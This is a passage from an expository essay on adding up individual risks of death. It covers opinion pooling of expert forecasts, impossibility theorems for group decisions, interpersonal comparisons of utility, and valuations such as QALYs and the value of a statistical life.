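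The total is exactly as uncertain as the risk to any one person when everyone's risk depends on the same event, as in Kent's example of a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people. If the true probability were ten times lower, each person's risk would be ten times lower, and the expected deaths would fall from 120 to 12, because there are no separate mistakes to cancel out.

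## Whose probabilities go into the total

If a dam has never failed, there are no deaths to check a forecast against. Two competent engineers may inspect it and estimate probabilities of failure that differ by a factor of a thousand. A regulator who wants the expected number of deaths must then choose one engineer's estimate or find a way to combine the two.

### Probability as personal belief

Bruno de Finetti, whose theorem about exchangeable beliefs appeared earlier, began his *Theory of Probability* (1974) with the words "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Costa (2026) writes in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that few sentences in the philosophy of probability have caused more confusion. De Finetti meant that probabilities exist only in people's minds, as degrees of belief.

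In a paper for a Berkeley symposium, de Finetti sided with those who think it is hopeless to base probabilities only on statistics or something similarly objective.

De Finetti measured beliefs by the prices people would accept for bets. An assessor who thinks Ann has a 1 in 2 chance of dying would consider 50p a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if she dies. De Finetti required these prices to be coherent, which means that no combination of bets at those prices can guarantee the assessor a loss.

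As the earlier example showed, an assessor who gives Ann a 1 in 2 chance of dying and Ben a 1 in 4 chance must expect 0.75 deaths. An assessor who expects a different total can be made to lose money on bets. Suppose the assessor thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 for each death. A critic could buy that ticket for 60p and sell the assessor separate tickets on Ann and Ben for 50p and 25p. The payouts cancel out however many people die, so the critic is certain to gain 15p. The assessor can avoid this only by pricing the combined ticket at 75p.

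Subjective probabilities do not make totals meaningless, but an assessor can be coherent and still be wrong. If one engineer thinks the dam has a 10% chance of failing and another thinks the chance is 0.01%, both can be coherent, and each will have a definite but very different total.

### One assessor for each sum

Suppose a new plant will release a toxin. The wind will carry it either to the 1,000 people who live north of the plant or to the 1,000 who live south of it, and 1% of the people on that side will die. Everyone on each side is 95% sure that the wind will blow toward the other side.

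| | A northerner's estimate | A southerner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the north | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected deaths in the south | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Each of the 2,000 residents expects 10 deaths in total. But if a regulator asks them for their own risk, each will say 0.05%, and the answers add up to one death. This sum combines northerners' estimates of the risk in the north with southerners' estimates of the risk in the south, and no resident believes the result.

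This is the mixing of assessors described earlier, and the regulator can avoid it by taking everyone's risk from the same assessor.

### Two ways to average forecasts

Suppose 1,000 people live below the dam and would all die if it failed. One engineer puts the chance of failure over the dam's lifetime at 10%, and the other at 0.01%.

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic average of the assessors' probabilities and may give some assessors more weight than others. With equal weights, probabilities of 10% and 0.01% average to about 5%.

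Geometric pooling multiplies the assessors' probabilities for each outcome, takes the root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When there are only two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

odds from the first engineer = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111

odds from the second engineer = 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999 = 0.0001

geometric mean = √(0.111 × 0.0001) = 0.0033, or a probability of about 0.33%

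| | Chance of failure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 10% | 100 |
| Second engineer | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Linear pooling | 5% | 50 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.33% | 3.3 |

The two averages differ fifteenfold, although they use the same forecasts and give the engineers equal weight.

The choice of pooling rule matters much less when forecasts are moderate. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Linear pooling gives 50% and geometric pooling 49%.

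For rare events, the highest forecast dominates a linear average. If the regulator gives the second engineer's forecast 90% of the weight, linear pooling still produces a 1% chance of failure, a hundred times that engineer's own figure. Geometric pooling with the same weights produces 0.02%. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, geometric pooling can naturally be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence.

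The right rule for combining the engineers' probabilities may depend on why they disagree. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think linear pooling is defensible as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best way to use the group's evidence. They prefer geometric pooling when assessors have the same information but interpret it differently.

When each assessor has separate information, Dietrich and List reject both kinds of average. Suppose two engineers start by giving a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One inspects the wall and the other the foundations, and each finds a problem that raises their estimate to 1%. Both averages are 1%. But each finding raised the odds about tenfold, so if the findings are independent evidence, together they should raise the odds about a hundredfold, to a probability of about 9%. Dietrich and List call the method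 that gives this answer multiplicative pooling.

Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes restrictive conditions under which geometric pooling gives the same answer as updating on the experts' opinions as evidence. One condition is that the experts started with the same probabilities. A regulator should therefore find out what each forecast is based on before averaging it with the others.

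### What goes wrong with each rule

With linear pooling, the answer can depend on whether probabilities are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose one engineer thinks an inspection has an 80% chance of finding cracks in a dam, and that a cracked dam has a 10% chance of failing. Another puts these chances at 20% and 50%. If the inspection finds cracks, pooling with equal weights and then updating gives an 18% chance of failure, while updating first and then pooling gives 30%.

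If the regulator averages the engineers' new forecasts, the chance of failure is (10% + 50%) ÷ 2, or 30%. If the regulator averaged their beliefs before the inspection and then updated, the answer is different:

average chance of cracks = (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5

average chance of cracks and failure = (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.09

chance of failure given cracks = 0.09 ÷ 0.5 = 18%

Geometric pooling gives 25% in either order, but Elkin and Pettigrew think the order may reasonably matter. The first engineer was more confident that there would be cracks, so the regulator now has reason to give that engineer more weight. With weights of 80% and 20%, the average of the new forecasts is also 18%.

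Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when every assessor considers them independent. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about the weather, but both are sure that the coin toss and the rain are independent.

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Sue | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Average | 42.5% | 55% | 20.75% |

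If heads and rain were still independent after averaging, the chance of both would be 42.5% × 55%, or about 23.4%, not 20.75%. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a bookmaker could exploit the difference. Bill and Sue sell four bets, one on each combination of coin and weather, and price some by averaging and others by multiplying. They receive $947.50 but must pay out $1,000 whatever happens.

They lose money because they use two inconsistent methods to set their prices. If they set all four prices by averaging, the total would be exactly $1,000. So the example shows that Bill and Sue can't use linear pooling and also insist on independence, but linear pooling alone doesn't guarantee a loss.

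The lost independence affects societal risk but not expected deaths. Suppose the two dam engineers also assess a dam in another country. Each gives it the same chance of failing as the first, and they agree that the two dams would fail independently. Linear pooling gives each dam a 5% chance of failing, but it gives a 0.5% chance that both fail, twice what independence would imply.

This makes sense because if one dam failed, the regulator would have more reason to trust the pessimistic engineer, and so to worry about the other dam. Dietrich and List likewise doubt that a group must preserve every independence its members agree on, since the agreement may be accidental. They also report that geometric pooling doesn't always preserve independence, although it would in the coin and dam examples.

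Geometric pooling can change the total even when everyone agrees on it. In the earlier example of the water supply, Clara and Hugo both expected 10 deaths, Clara from a 1% risk to each of 1,000 people and Hugo from a 10% risk to each of 100 people on one street. Hugo gave everyone else zero risk, but geometric pooling can't properly handle zeros, so suppose he gives them a 1 in 1 million risk instead. Geometric pooling then gives a risk of about 3.2% on the street and 0.01% elsewhere, for a total of 3.3 deaths. Linear pooling gives 10, because adding up the averaged risks gives the same result as averaging the two totals.

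Elkin and Pettigrew explain that no rule producing a single set of probabilities can meet all four of these conditions:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that assessors give to that event.
- If all assessors have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
- The rule does not simply copy one assessor.
- It makes no difference whether assessors update on shared evidence before or after pooling.

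When there are more than two possible outcomes, the first two conditions allow only linear pooling, which violates one of the others. Dietrich and List add that linear pooling can't give an assessor different weights for different events. A regulator may want to trust a chemist more about leaks and an engineer more about explosions, but the pooled probabilities might then not add up.

### Harsanyi's theorem

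So far the assessors have disagreed only about probabilities. A regulator who chooses a policy for a whole society must also deal with people wanting different things. Economists represent what each person wants with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for that person.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe its assumptions. Each person prefers the option with the highest expected utility, and so does society. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is also indifferent. Under these conditions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

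society's utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Minimising expected deaths is the special case in which each person has a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and everyone is weighted equally. Society then prefers the option with the most expected survivors. The theorem does not require these utilities or weights, which depend on how we compare benefits to different people.

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues call this rather restrictive, since people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them.

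### When beliefs and values both differ

Combining people's preferences is much harder when they don't share probabilities. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a society that forms its probabilities from individuals' probabilities and its utilities from their utilities. Such a society cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless it has a dictator, one person whose preferences it adopts.

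Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar results by starting from preferences. He assumed that society, like each individual, has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and maximises expected utility. He then considered different versions of the Pareto condition, which requires society to respect unanimous preferences:

| Version | What it requires | Result |
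|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society | A form of dictatorship |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, so does society | A form of dictatorship |
| Strong Pareto | If nobody prefers B to A and at least one person prefers A, so does society | No solution |

These results require some technical assumptions and enough difference in people's beliefs and values. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), an earlier version of the article, gives an example in which a less extreme solution exists because those differences are more limited.

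Suppose two people have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and utilities u₁ and u₂. If society averages the probabilities and the utilities separately, it multiplies (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2 by (u₁ + u₂) ÷ 2. The result includes p₁u₂ and p₂u₁, which combine one person's beliefs with the other's values. Neither person uses these combinations to make decisions, so society can reject an option that both prefer. Society could avoid this by adding only p₁u₁ and p₂u₂, but then usually no single set of probabilities and utilities would produce society's preferences.

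Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes an insurer who faces the same difficulty when asking a panel of experts to rank possible new policies. The insurer wants to respect the experts' unanimous rankings and also to have consistent beliefs and values.

Mongin tried to avoid the problem by letting the value of an outcome depend on what else happens. For example, money may be worth less to someone who is about to die. If this dependence is unrestricted, the impossibility disappears, but an observer can no longer work out people's probabilities from their preferences. When Mongin added assumptions that let an observer work out the probabilities again, a more limited form of the impossibility returned.

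### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues reply that society need not respect every unanimous preference. In their example, two gentlemen may fight a duel that one of them will not survive. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore want to fight:

each man's expected utility = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

But their beliefs are incompatible, since they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. If p is any shared probability that the first man wins, their expected utilities are:

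first man = p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

second man = (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

sum = −4

The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, so the sum is −4 whatever the value of p. Adding the two utilities assumes they are on the same scale, but the example works without this assumption, because each man will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5 in 6, and no shared probability can give both men such a high chance.

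An earlier version of *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) concludes that at least one of the men is wrong. Even if no probability is right or wrong, as a strict follower of de Finetti might object, nobody can coherently hold both men's beliefs. The society in Mongin's theorem has only one set of probabilities, so it can't accept both men's reasons for fighting.

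Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and report that Mongin also blamed it for the impossibility results. It can also occur in the example of the plant and the wind. Suppose every resident would accept the plant in return for jobs if their own risk was below 1 in 1,000. They all put their own risk at 1 in 2,000, so they all vote for the plant. But under any shared probability, at least one side has a risk of 1 in 200 or more and should vote against it.

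Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement to duel does not show that the duel is good for them. Society might still allow it for other reasons, such as respect for the men's freedom. In the 2001 version, they compare the case to that of Mary, who picks a cup because she thinks it contains coffee, when everyone else is convinced it contains tea. Others may let Mary choose for herself without thinking she has chosen the better drink.

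### Respecting only agreement on probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities involved. Their restricted condition requires society to be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on how likely each outcome is under each option.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a linear combination of individuals' probabilities, and likewise for utilities. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Each person is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it does not. Society must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a probability of 50%. They extend this reasoning to show that society's probabilities must be a linear combination of individuals'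 probabilities.

The theorem lets a regulator combine different beliefs and values, but it does not determine the weights. Its basic form allows one person to have all the weight unless further conditions prevent this.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief would lead everyone to have it. The duel and the plant both fail this test. People need not actually agree on the probabilities, so the test can still respect unanimous choices when their beliefs differ in harmless ways.

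Agreement on a probability can mislead as well. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the objection that the restricted condition may force society to accept a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. For example, the engineers who inspected the wall and the foundations both give a 1% chance of failure, so the condition requires society to use 1%, although their combined evidence supports about 9%. Officials should therefore ask assessors to share their evidence before treating agreement as a reason to stop investigating.

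### An official probability

A regulator could instead adopt one set of probabilities and take responsibility for it. The Dutch authorities did something similar when they prescribed a single model for industrial risks. People who disagree with the official figure need not change their minds. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, in which everyone adopts the collective opinion as their own, from a compromise, in which people use it only when acting for the group.

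If the regulator adopts one set of probabilities, the total is coherent and the public knows whom to blame if it is wrong. In the example of the plant and the wind, the regulator would report 10 expected deaths rather than one. But it may have to reject a proposal that every resident supports, and it needs a better justification than its own authority. Gilboa and colleagues worry that leaders might use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities. But a regulator can adopt one set of probabilities and still give everyone's welfare the same weight.

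### Ranges instead of a single figure

The regulator could also report a range of 0.1 to 100 expected deaths for the dam, without choosing between the engineers. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) develops a formal version of this idea, in which society considers a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of individual beliefs. If everyone agrees on the probability of an event, the set contains only that value for it.

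The total risk can have a single value even when each individual's risk has a range. In the wind example, a northerner's risk may be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.95%, depending on whose beliefs we use, but the expected number of deaths is 10 in every case.

When the total also has a range, the regulator can check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose the money to make the dam safe could instead fund a medical programme that would save 2 lives. Repairing the dam saves more lives on average if its chance of failure is above 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. Both the linear average of 5% and the geometric average of 0.33% are above this, so repair is the better choice with either one. If the programme would save 10 lives, the threshold rises to 1%, and the decision depends on which average the regulator uses.

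The optimistic engineer, whose figure is 0.01%, would choose the medical programme in both cases. A regulator who acts only when every probability in the range supports the same choice could therefore not decide. Adding assessors can make this worse, because one eccentric who puts the chance of failure at 90% would raise the top of the range to 900 deaths.

Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping a list of the assessors' separate probabilities meets all their conditions for pooling, including preserving independence. Filling in the range between those probabilities does not preserve independence. They acknowledge that both methods can be too inclusive. A list also leaves the regulator with the original disagreement, though the public can at least see how large it is.

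### Weighting experts by their record

If some assessors are better than others, the regulator may want to give their forecasts more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that sets the weights by testing experts on questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

For each unknown quantity, experts usually give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If an expert answers 20 test questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only 8 is overconfident. One who gives enormous ranges may be right more often but tells the analyst very little. Cooke's method therefore gives more weight to experts whose ranges are well calibrated and narrow, then takes a weighted arithmetic average of all the experts' forecasts for the real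 question.

Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions lets the regulator justify the weights without relying on the experts' reputation or on whether their conclusions are convenient. But a fair test of the method needs questions that the analyst did not use to set the weights, since experts who did well on the original questions may partly have been lucky. Test questions that resemble a disaster with no precedent are also hard to find.

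Even good weights don't settle which pooling rule to use. If the optimistic dam engineer gets 90% of the weight, linear pooling gives a 1% chance of failure and geometric pooling gives 0.02%. That fiftyfold gap is larger than when the engineers had equal weight.

### How much of the objection remains

The subjectivist is right that the evidence may not determine a single total. Two coherent assessors can disagree by a factor of a thousand, and a regulator who averages their forecasts must choose how to average them, which could change the answer by a factor of fifteen. When people's values differ too, no method can respect every unanimous preference and also meet all the other conditions in the impossibility theorems.

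But refusing to add individual risks would not remove the disagreement. As with the rival models of cancer risk, a resident below the dam would face the same choice of figures for her own risk. If the regulator can justify giving her one of these figures, it can use the same assessor or pooling rule for her 999 neighbours and add up the results. Otherwise, it should report the separate forecasts to both her and the public.

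## Whether harms to different people share a scale

Even if everyone accepts the same probabilities, a critic can object to adding up the harms. The same injury may harm Ann much more than Ben. If nobody can tell how the two losses compare, adding them looks as pointless as adding a weight to a temperature. Adams raised the problem when he wrote that risks lack a common denominator, but economists had been arguing about it since the 1930s.

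### Robbins and the Brahmin

Early welfare economists defended progressive taxes by arguing that an extra dollar gives less satisfaction to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* calls this their favourite demonstration.

The British economist Lionel Robbins attacked the argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). We can observe that Ann prefers tea to coffee, and how much coffee she would give up for a cup of tea, but nothing she does will show whether she enjoys her tea more than Ben does his. Robbins thought a blood test would not help, because it would measure blood and not satisfaction.

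In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) recalls a story about an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that utilitarianism couldn't be right, since he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with this but could think of no experiment that would prove the Brahmin wrong.

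He thought officials should keep treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but on ethical grounds, without claiming that science had shown it. He described the practical implications of his disagreement with fellow economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

*Values in Economic Science* reports that a significant part of the profession did not accept Robbins's strict requirement before 1939, when the "New Welfare Economics" began to do without comparisons between people. The strictest version of that approach, which *Toward a Reconstruction* defends, counts a change as a gain for society only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Hardly any safety rule meets that test. An economist applying it could not say that society gained from a rule that saved 1,000 lives but cost one unwilling shareholder a pound.

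### Can anyone compare satisfactions?

Harsanyi replied to Robbins in the 1955 paper that contains his theorem about adding utilities. He argued that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one feels more than the other, and that scientists in any other field would dismiss such a supposition. When people behave differently, the difference has causes, such as health or upbringing, which psychologists can study. On his account, we compare Ann with Ben by asking how we would feel with each one's body, history and tastes.

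This doesn't prove the Brahmin wrong, but it means he needs evidence for his claim. It also leaves the comparison imprecise. Most people would agree that a broken leg hurts Ann more than a bruise hurts Ben, but few would say exactly how many times more.

In *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, Narens and Luce (1983) doubt that our everyday comparisons show that utility can be compared between people. A shared convention might lead people to agree that one person's broken leg is worse than another's bruise, without anyone having measured anything.

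The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth suggested a measurable unit of benefit, the smallest difference a person notices. Suppose Ann notices when her room becomes 1°C warmer, and Ben only when his becomes 2°C warmer. Heating both rooms from 14°C to 18°C then gives Ann four units of benefit and Ben two. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* defends this idea and supports it with a theorem that assumes a weak condition on how society's preferences respond to each individual's. The idea is a good answer to the objection that sums of utility are meaningless. But the unit may be unfair, because Ann might simply be better at noticing temperatures, which seems a poor reason to heat her room first.

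Governments already use a cruder unit, such as the UK Treasury's wellbeing year. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), a guide to appraising public spending, defines this as a one-point change in a person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. An official who adds up these points assumes that Ann's move from 4 to 5 is worth as much as Ben's move from 7 to 8. Kaminitz, in *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction*, points out that life satisfaction surveys have turned the old theoretical problem of comparing satisfaction between people into a practical one.

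### Units and levels

A sum of benefits needs less than Robbins's critics and supporters sometimes suppose. Suppose a council may ban lorries from a street at night. Ann would sleep better, and Ben, who drives a lorry, would have a longer journey. Each rates their life on a private scale:

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | −1 |

If Ann had started her scale at 100, she would have gone from 103 to 107, and her gain would still be 4. So the council doesn't need to know whether Ann is happier than Ben, unless it wants to help whoever is worse off. But if Ann had used units ten times as large, her gain would be 0.4. The total change would fall from +3 to −0.6, and the ban would look harmful.

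The council therefore needs an exchange rate, k, which is the number of Ben's units that equal one of Ann's:

change in the total = k × Ann's change + Ben's change

The economist Amartya Sen noticed that writers had considered only the two extremes, in which we either know k exactly or know nothing about it. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, worked out what happens in between. Suppose the council is sure only that one of Ann's units is worth between half and twice one of Ben's:

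| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Total if k = 0.5 | Total if k = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban lorries at night | +4 | −1 | +1 | +7 | Better than doing nothing |
| Ban lorries all day | +5 | −5 | −2.5 | +5 | Undecided |
| Stop Ben parking in the street | +1 | −3 | −2.5 | −1 | Worse than doing nothing |

The council can approve the night ban and reject the parking rule without settling the value of k. As the range for k narrows, the council can rank more proposals. If k had no limits, the council could rank only proposals on which Ann and Ben agree, which is the position of the strictest followers of Robbins.

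Sen's example is the burning of Rome, which Nero is supposed to have enjoyed. To say that the fire left the Romans as a group worse off, we have to compare Nero's pleasure with everyone else's losses, but only very roughly. Many safety decisions also need only a rough comparison. If a junction would prevent one death but cause fifty bent bumpers, a council can approve it without knowing exactly how many bent bumpers would be as bad as a death.

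### Counting deaths and years

Expected deaths avoid the problem of comparing satisfaction between people, because deaths can be counted without knowing how much each victim enjoyed life. As Slovic argued, counting each death equally is a value judgement, but it is the kind that Robbins was willing to make openly. People who object to equal weights usually want different ones, such as more weight for children.

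One alternative is to count the years people lose. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and a QALY has the same value whoever receives it. But setting the fractions still requires comparisons between people. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that the fractions often come from surveys or models rather than the preferences of the individuals concerned.

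Even one government may use several values for a QALY. The committee, which reviews the evidence behind British regulations, reports that the health department used £70,000 to appraise policies. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, generally used £20,000 to £30,000, and more for very rare diseases. Without discounting future years, the loss of 40 years of full health through a death would count as £2.8 million at the health department's value and £800,000 to £1.2 million at NICE's.

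### What the value of a statistical life measures

A regulator who wants to compare deaths with costs can also use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Removing the risk from all of them prevents one expected death:

expected deaths prevented = 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1

total they would pay = 100,000 × $100 = $10 million

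The value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million, but nobody has named a price for certain death, and most people would not accept it for any sum.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At this value, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $142 per person.

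Economists infer such values from behaviour, for example from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, or ask people in surveys. HM Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and advises officials to use them only when there is no robust evidence from people's actual choices. Its value for a QALY nevertheless comes from surveys. A report that the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* page listed in July 2026 draws on 277 valuation studies.

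The method adds dollars instead of feelings, but it still compares minds, because adding Ann's dollars to Ben's treats a dollar as worth the same to both. This assumption matters when one is much richer.

### Rich and poor

Suppose half of the 100,000 people are rich and would pay $150 each, and the other half are poor and would pay $50 each. Together they would still pay $10 million, but the value of a statistical life, calculated separately for each group, would be $15 million for the rich and $5 million for the poor. The poor may want to live just as much, but they have less money and other urgent uses for it.

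American agencies normally apply one average value to everybody. The Department of Transportation raises its figure as real incomes grow, but does not use a lower one for people who are poor today.

Sunstein argued in *Valuing Life* (2004) against using a single value for a statistical life. People would pay different amounts to avoid different risks, he said, so a regulator who respects their wishes should use different values. Suppose a rule would cost each poor person $80 and remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $100, so the rule would pass. But if each of them would pay only $50 for it, the rule would leave them each $30 worse off by their own judgement.

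The argument depends on who pays. If an employer bears the whole cost, the poor workers get a free benefit that they value at $50, and using the lower value would deny it to them. Sunstein accepts that such cases are harder. Critics add that a government should not put a lower price on poor people's deaths. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object to pricing lives at all, partly because willingness to pay favours people with more money.

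HM Treasury's method for other benefits moves in the opposite direction. When officials analyse how a policy affects different income groups, they may multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A group on half the national median income has a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median about 0.4. The exponent of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence on how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. The weights compare the value of a pound to different people, a comparison that Robbins said no one could test. Officials must also show the unweighted figures, so a reader who shares his doubts can ignore the weights.

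The weights can even reverse the order of the values. If people on half the median income would pay half the standard amount for safety and are given a weight of 2.5, the weighted value of preventing a death among them is 0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.2 times the standard value. Using a single value for everyone falls between the unweighted and weighted approaches, and it needs an ethical defence as much as either.

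### Children and old people

If a regulator divided $14.2 million by 40 years, each lost year would be worth $355,000, and the death of someone with 10 years left would be valued at $3.55 million. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes a more careful way to relate the values of deaths, life years and QALYs, using gains in life expectancy as the common measure.

Valuing lives differently by age has caused more trouble in public than in theory. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for the lives of people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and the "senior discount" caused an outcry.

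In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure, in tests of how much its results depended on its assumptions. It withdrew this policy in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026).

The notice gives several reasons. The evidence came from only four surveys, and some covered unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The surveys were about illnesses such as cancer, not dangerous products. The value would also have halved on a child's 18th birthday. And doubling it could make the commission seem to exaggerate the benefits of rules it already wanted, which might lead a court to strike them down.

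These are strong objections to that multiplier, but parents or the public may still value children's safety more than adults'. The commission also said it could give children priority for other reasons.

### Which deaths people dread

Britain's Health and Safety Executive paid for research into whether it should spend more to prevent deaths that people especially fear. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports the research. In the first study, researchers from Newcastle asked 78 people about their own safety. Participants had to accept an extra 10 in 50 million chance of death from one of two causes, and chose which. They then said how large the increase from that cause would have to be before they switched to the other.

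If someone is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in a fire and an extra 30 in 50 million chance of dying as a pedestrian, they treat death by fire as three times as bad. To separate dread from other influences, the researchers asked each question twice. The first time, they gave only the size of the two existing risks and labelled the causes with letters. The second time, they named the causes, and they took the change in the answers as the effect of dread.

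People dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. The calculation the researchers considered most dependable put dread of train accidents at about 3.5 times that of pedestrian accidents, and dread of fires in public places at 2.8 times. The exact figures are not very reliable. Another calculation put dread of car accidents at 2,036 times that of pedestrian accidents, but this fell to 1.03 times when the researchers removed one extreme answer.

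The participants' choices about which risk to increase matter more for adding up risks. Offered an increase in a risk of 400 in 50 million or in a risk of 10 in 50 million, 53 of them tended to choose the smaller risk and let it grow towards the size of the larger one. Someone who only wants to survive should be almost indifferent between the two increases. At the extreme, these participants would nearly double their overall chance of death to avoid a small addition to a risk that was already large.

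In earlier surveys, people would pay only 83% as much to prevent a death on the railway as on the road, although they dreaded train accidents. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, the figure rose to 100%. Chilton and colleagues suggest that the low risk of train travel cancels out the dread. Their statistical test had only five data points, and they admit that its good fit is probably due in large part to the small sample. They recommended valuing the prevention of a death at the road figure, £1.38 million in 2004 prices, for all the causes they studied.

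### Blame, suffering and age

For the same report, a team from East Anglia, Durham and London instead showed people pairs of imaginary events and asked which was worse. The team wanted them to answer as citizens. The events differed in the number of deaths, the victims' ages, how long and how badly the victims suffered, and who was to blame.

From 3,401 answers, the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to the badness of a death. They gave a weight of 1 to the death of someone over 60 who suffers mildly for a few minutes, with nobody to blame:

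| Feature | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| Victim is under 17 | +0.53 |
| Victim is 17 to 40 | +0.29 |
| Victim is 40 to 60 | +0.12 |
| Quality of life is a lot worse before death | +0.20 |
| Suffering lasts 3 to 5 years | +0.32 |
| Another individual is to blame | +0.30 |
| Business or government is to blame | +0.35 |
| The victim is to blame | −0.23 |

A rail passenger's death, as the survey described it, scores 1.83 and a car driver's 1.06, so the passenger's death counts about 1.7 times as much. But the survey described drivers as responsible for their own deaths, and business or government as responsible for the passengers'. If another motorist had caused the driver's death, the ratio would fall to 1.16. Answers to individual questions show the same pattern. When told the causes, 73% of participants thought the deaths of 10 rail passengers were worse than those of 25 drivers, but only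 41% thought they were worse than the deaths of 25 car passengers killed by other people.

Citizens may care more about who is at fault than about trains. A regulator might accept this as a reason to make companies pay for safety but still doubt that a careless driver's death is a smaller loss.

The participants were also surprisingly insensitive to the number of deaths. In the version of the model behind these weights, 50 deaths are only 1.6 times as bad as 10 deaths of the same kind, whereas counting each death equally would make them five times as bad. Few people would defend the lower figure after thinking about it, and the model predicted some answers poorly. The study is useful evidence that blame and suffering matter to people, but it's a weak basis for replacing equal counting with precise weights.

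### A total that does not decide

To call a sum meaningless is to say that nobody can explain what it measures. Someone can accept that expected deaths, QALYs and willingness to pay all measure something, and still deny that we should minimise or maximise the total. Several philosophers have taken this position.

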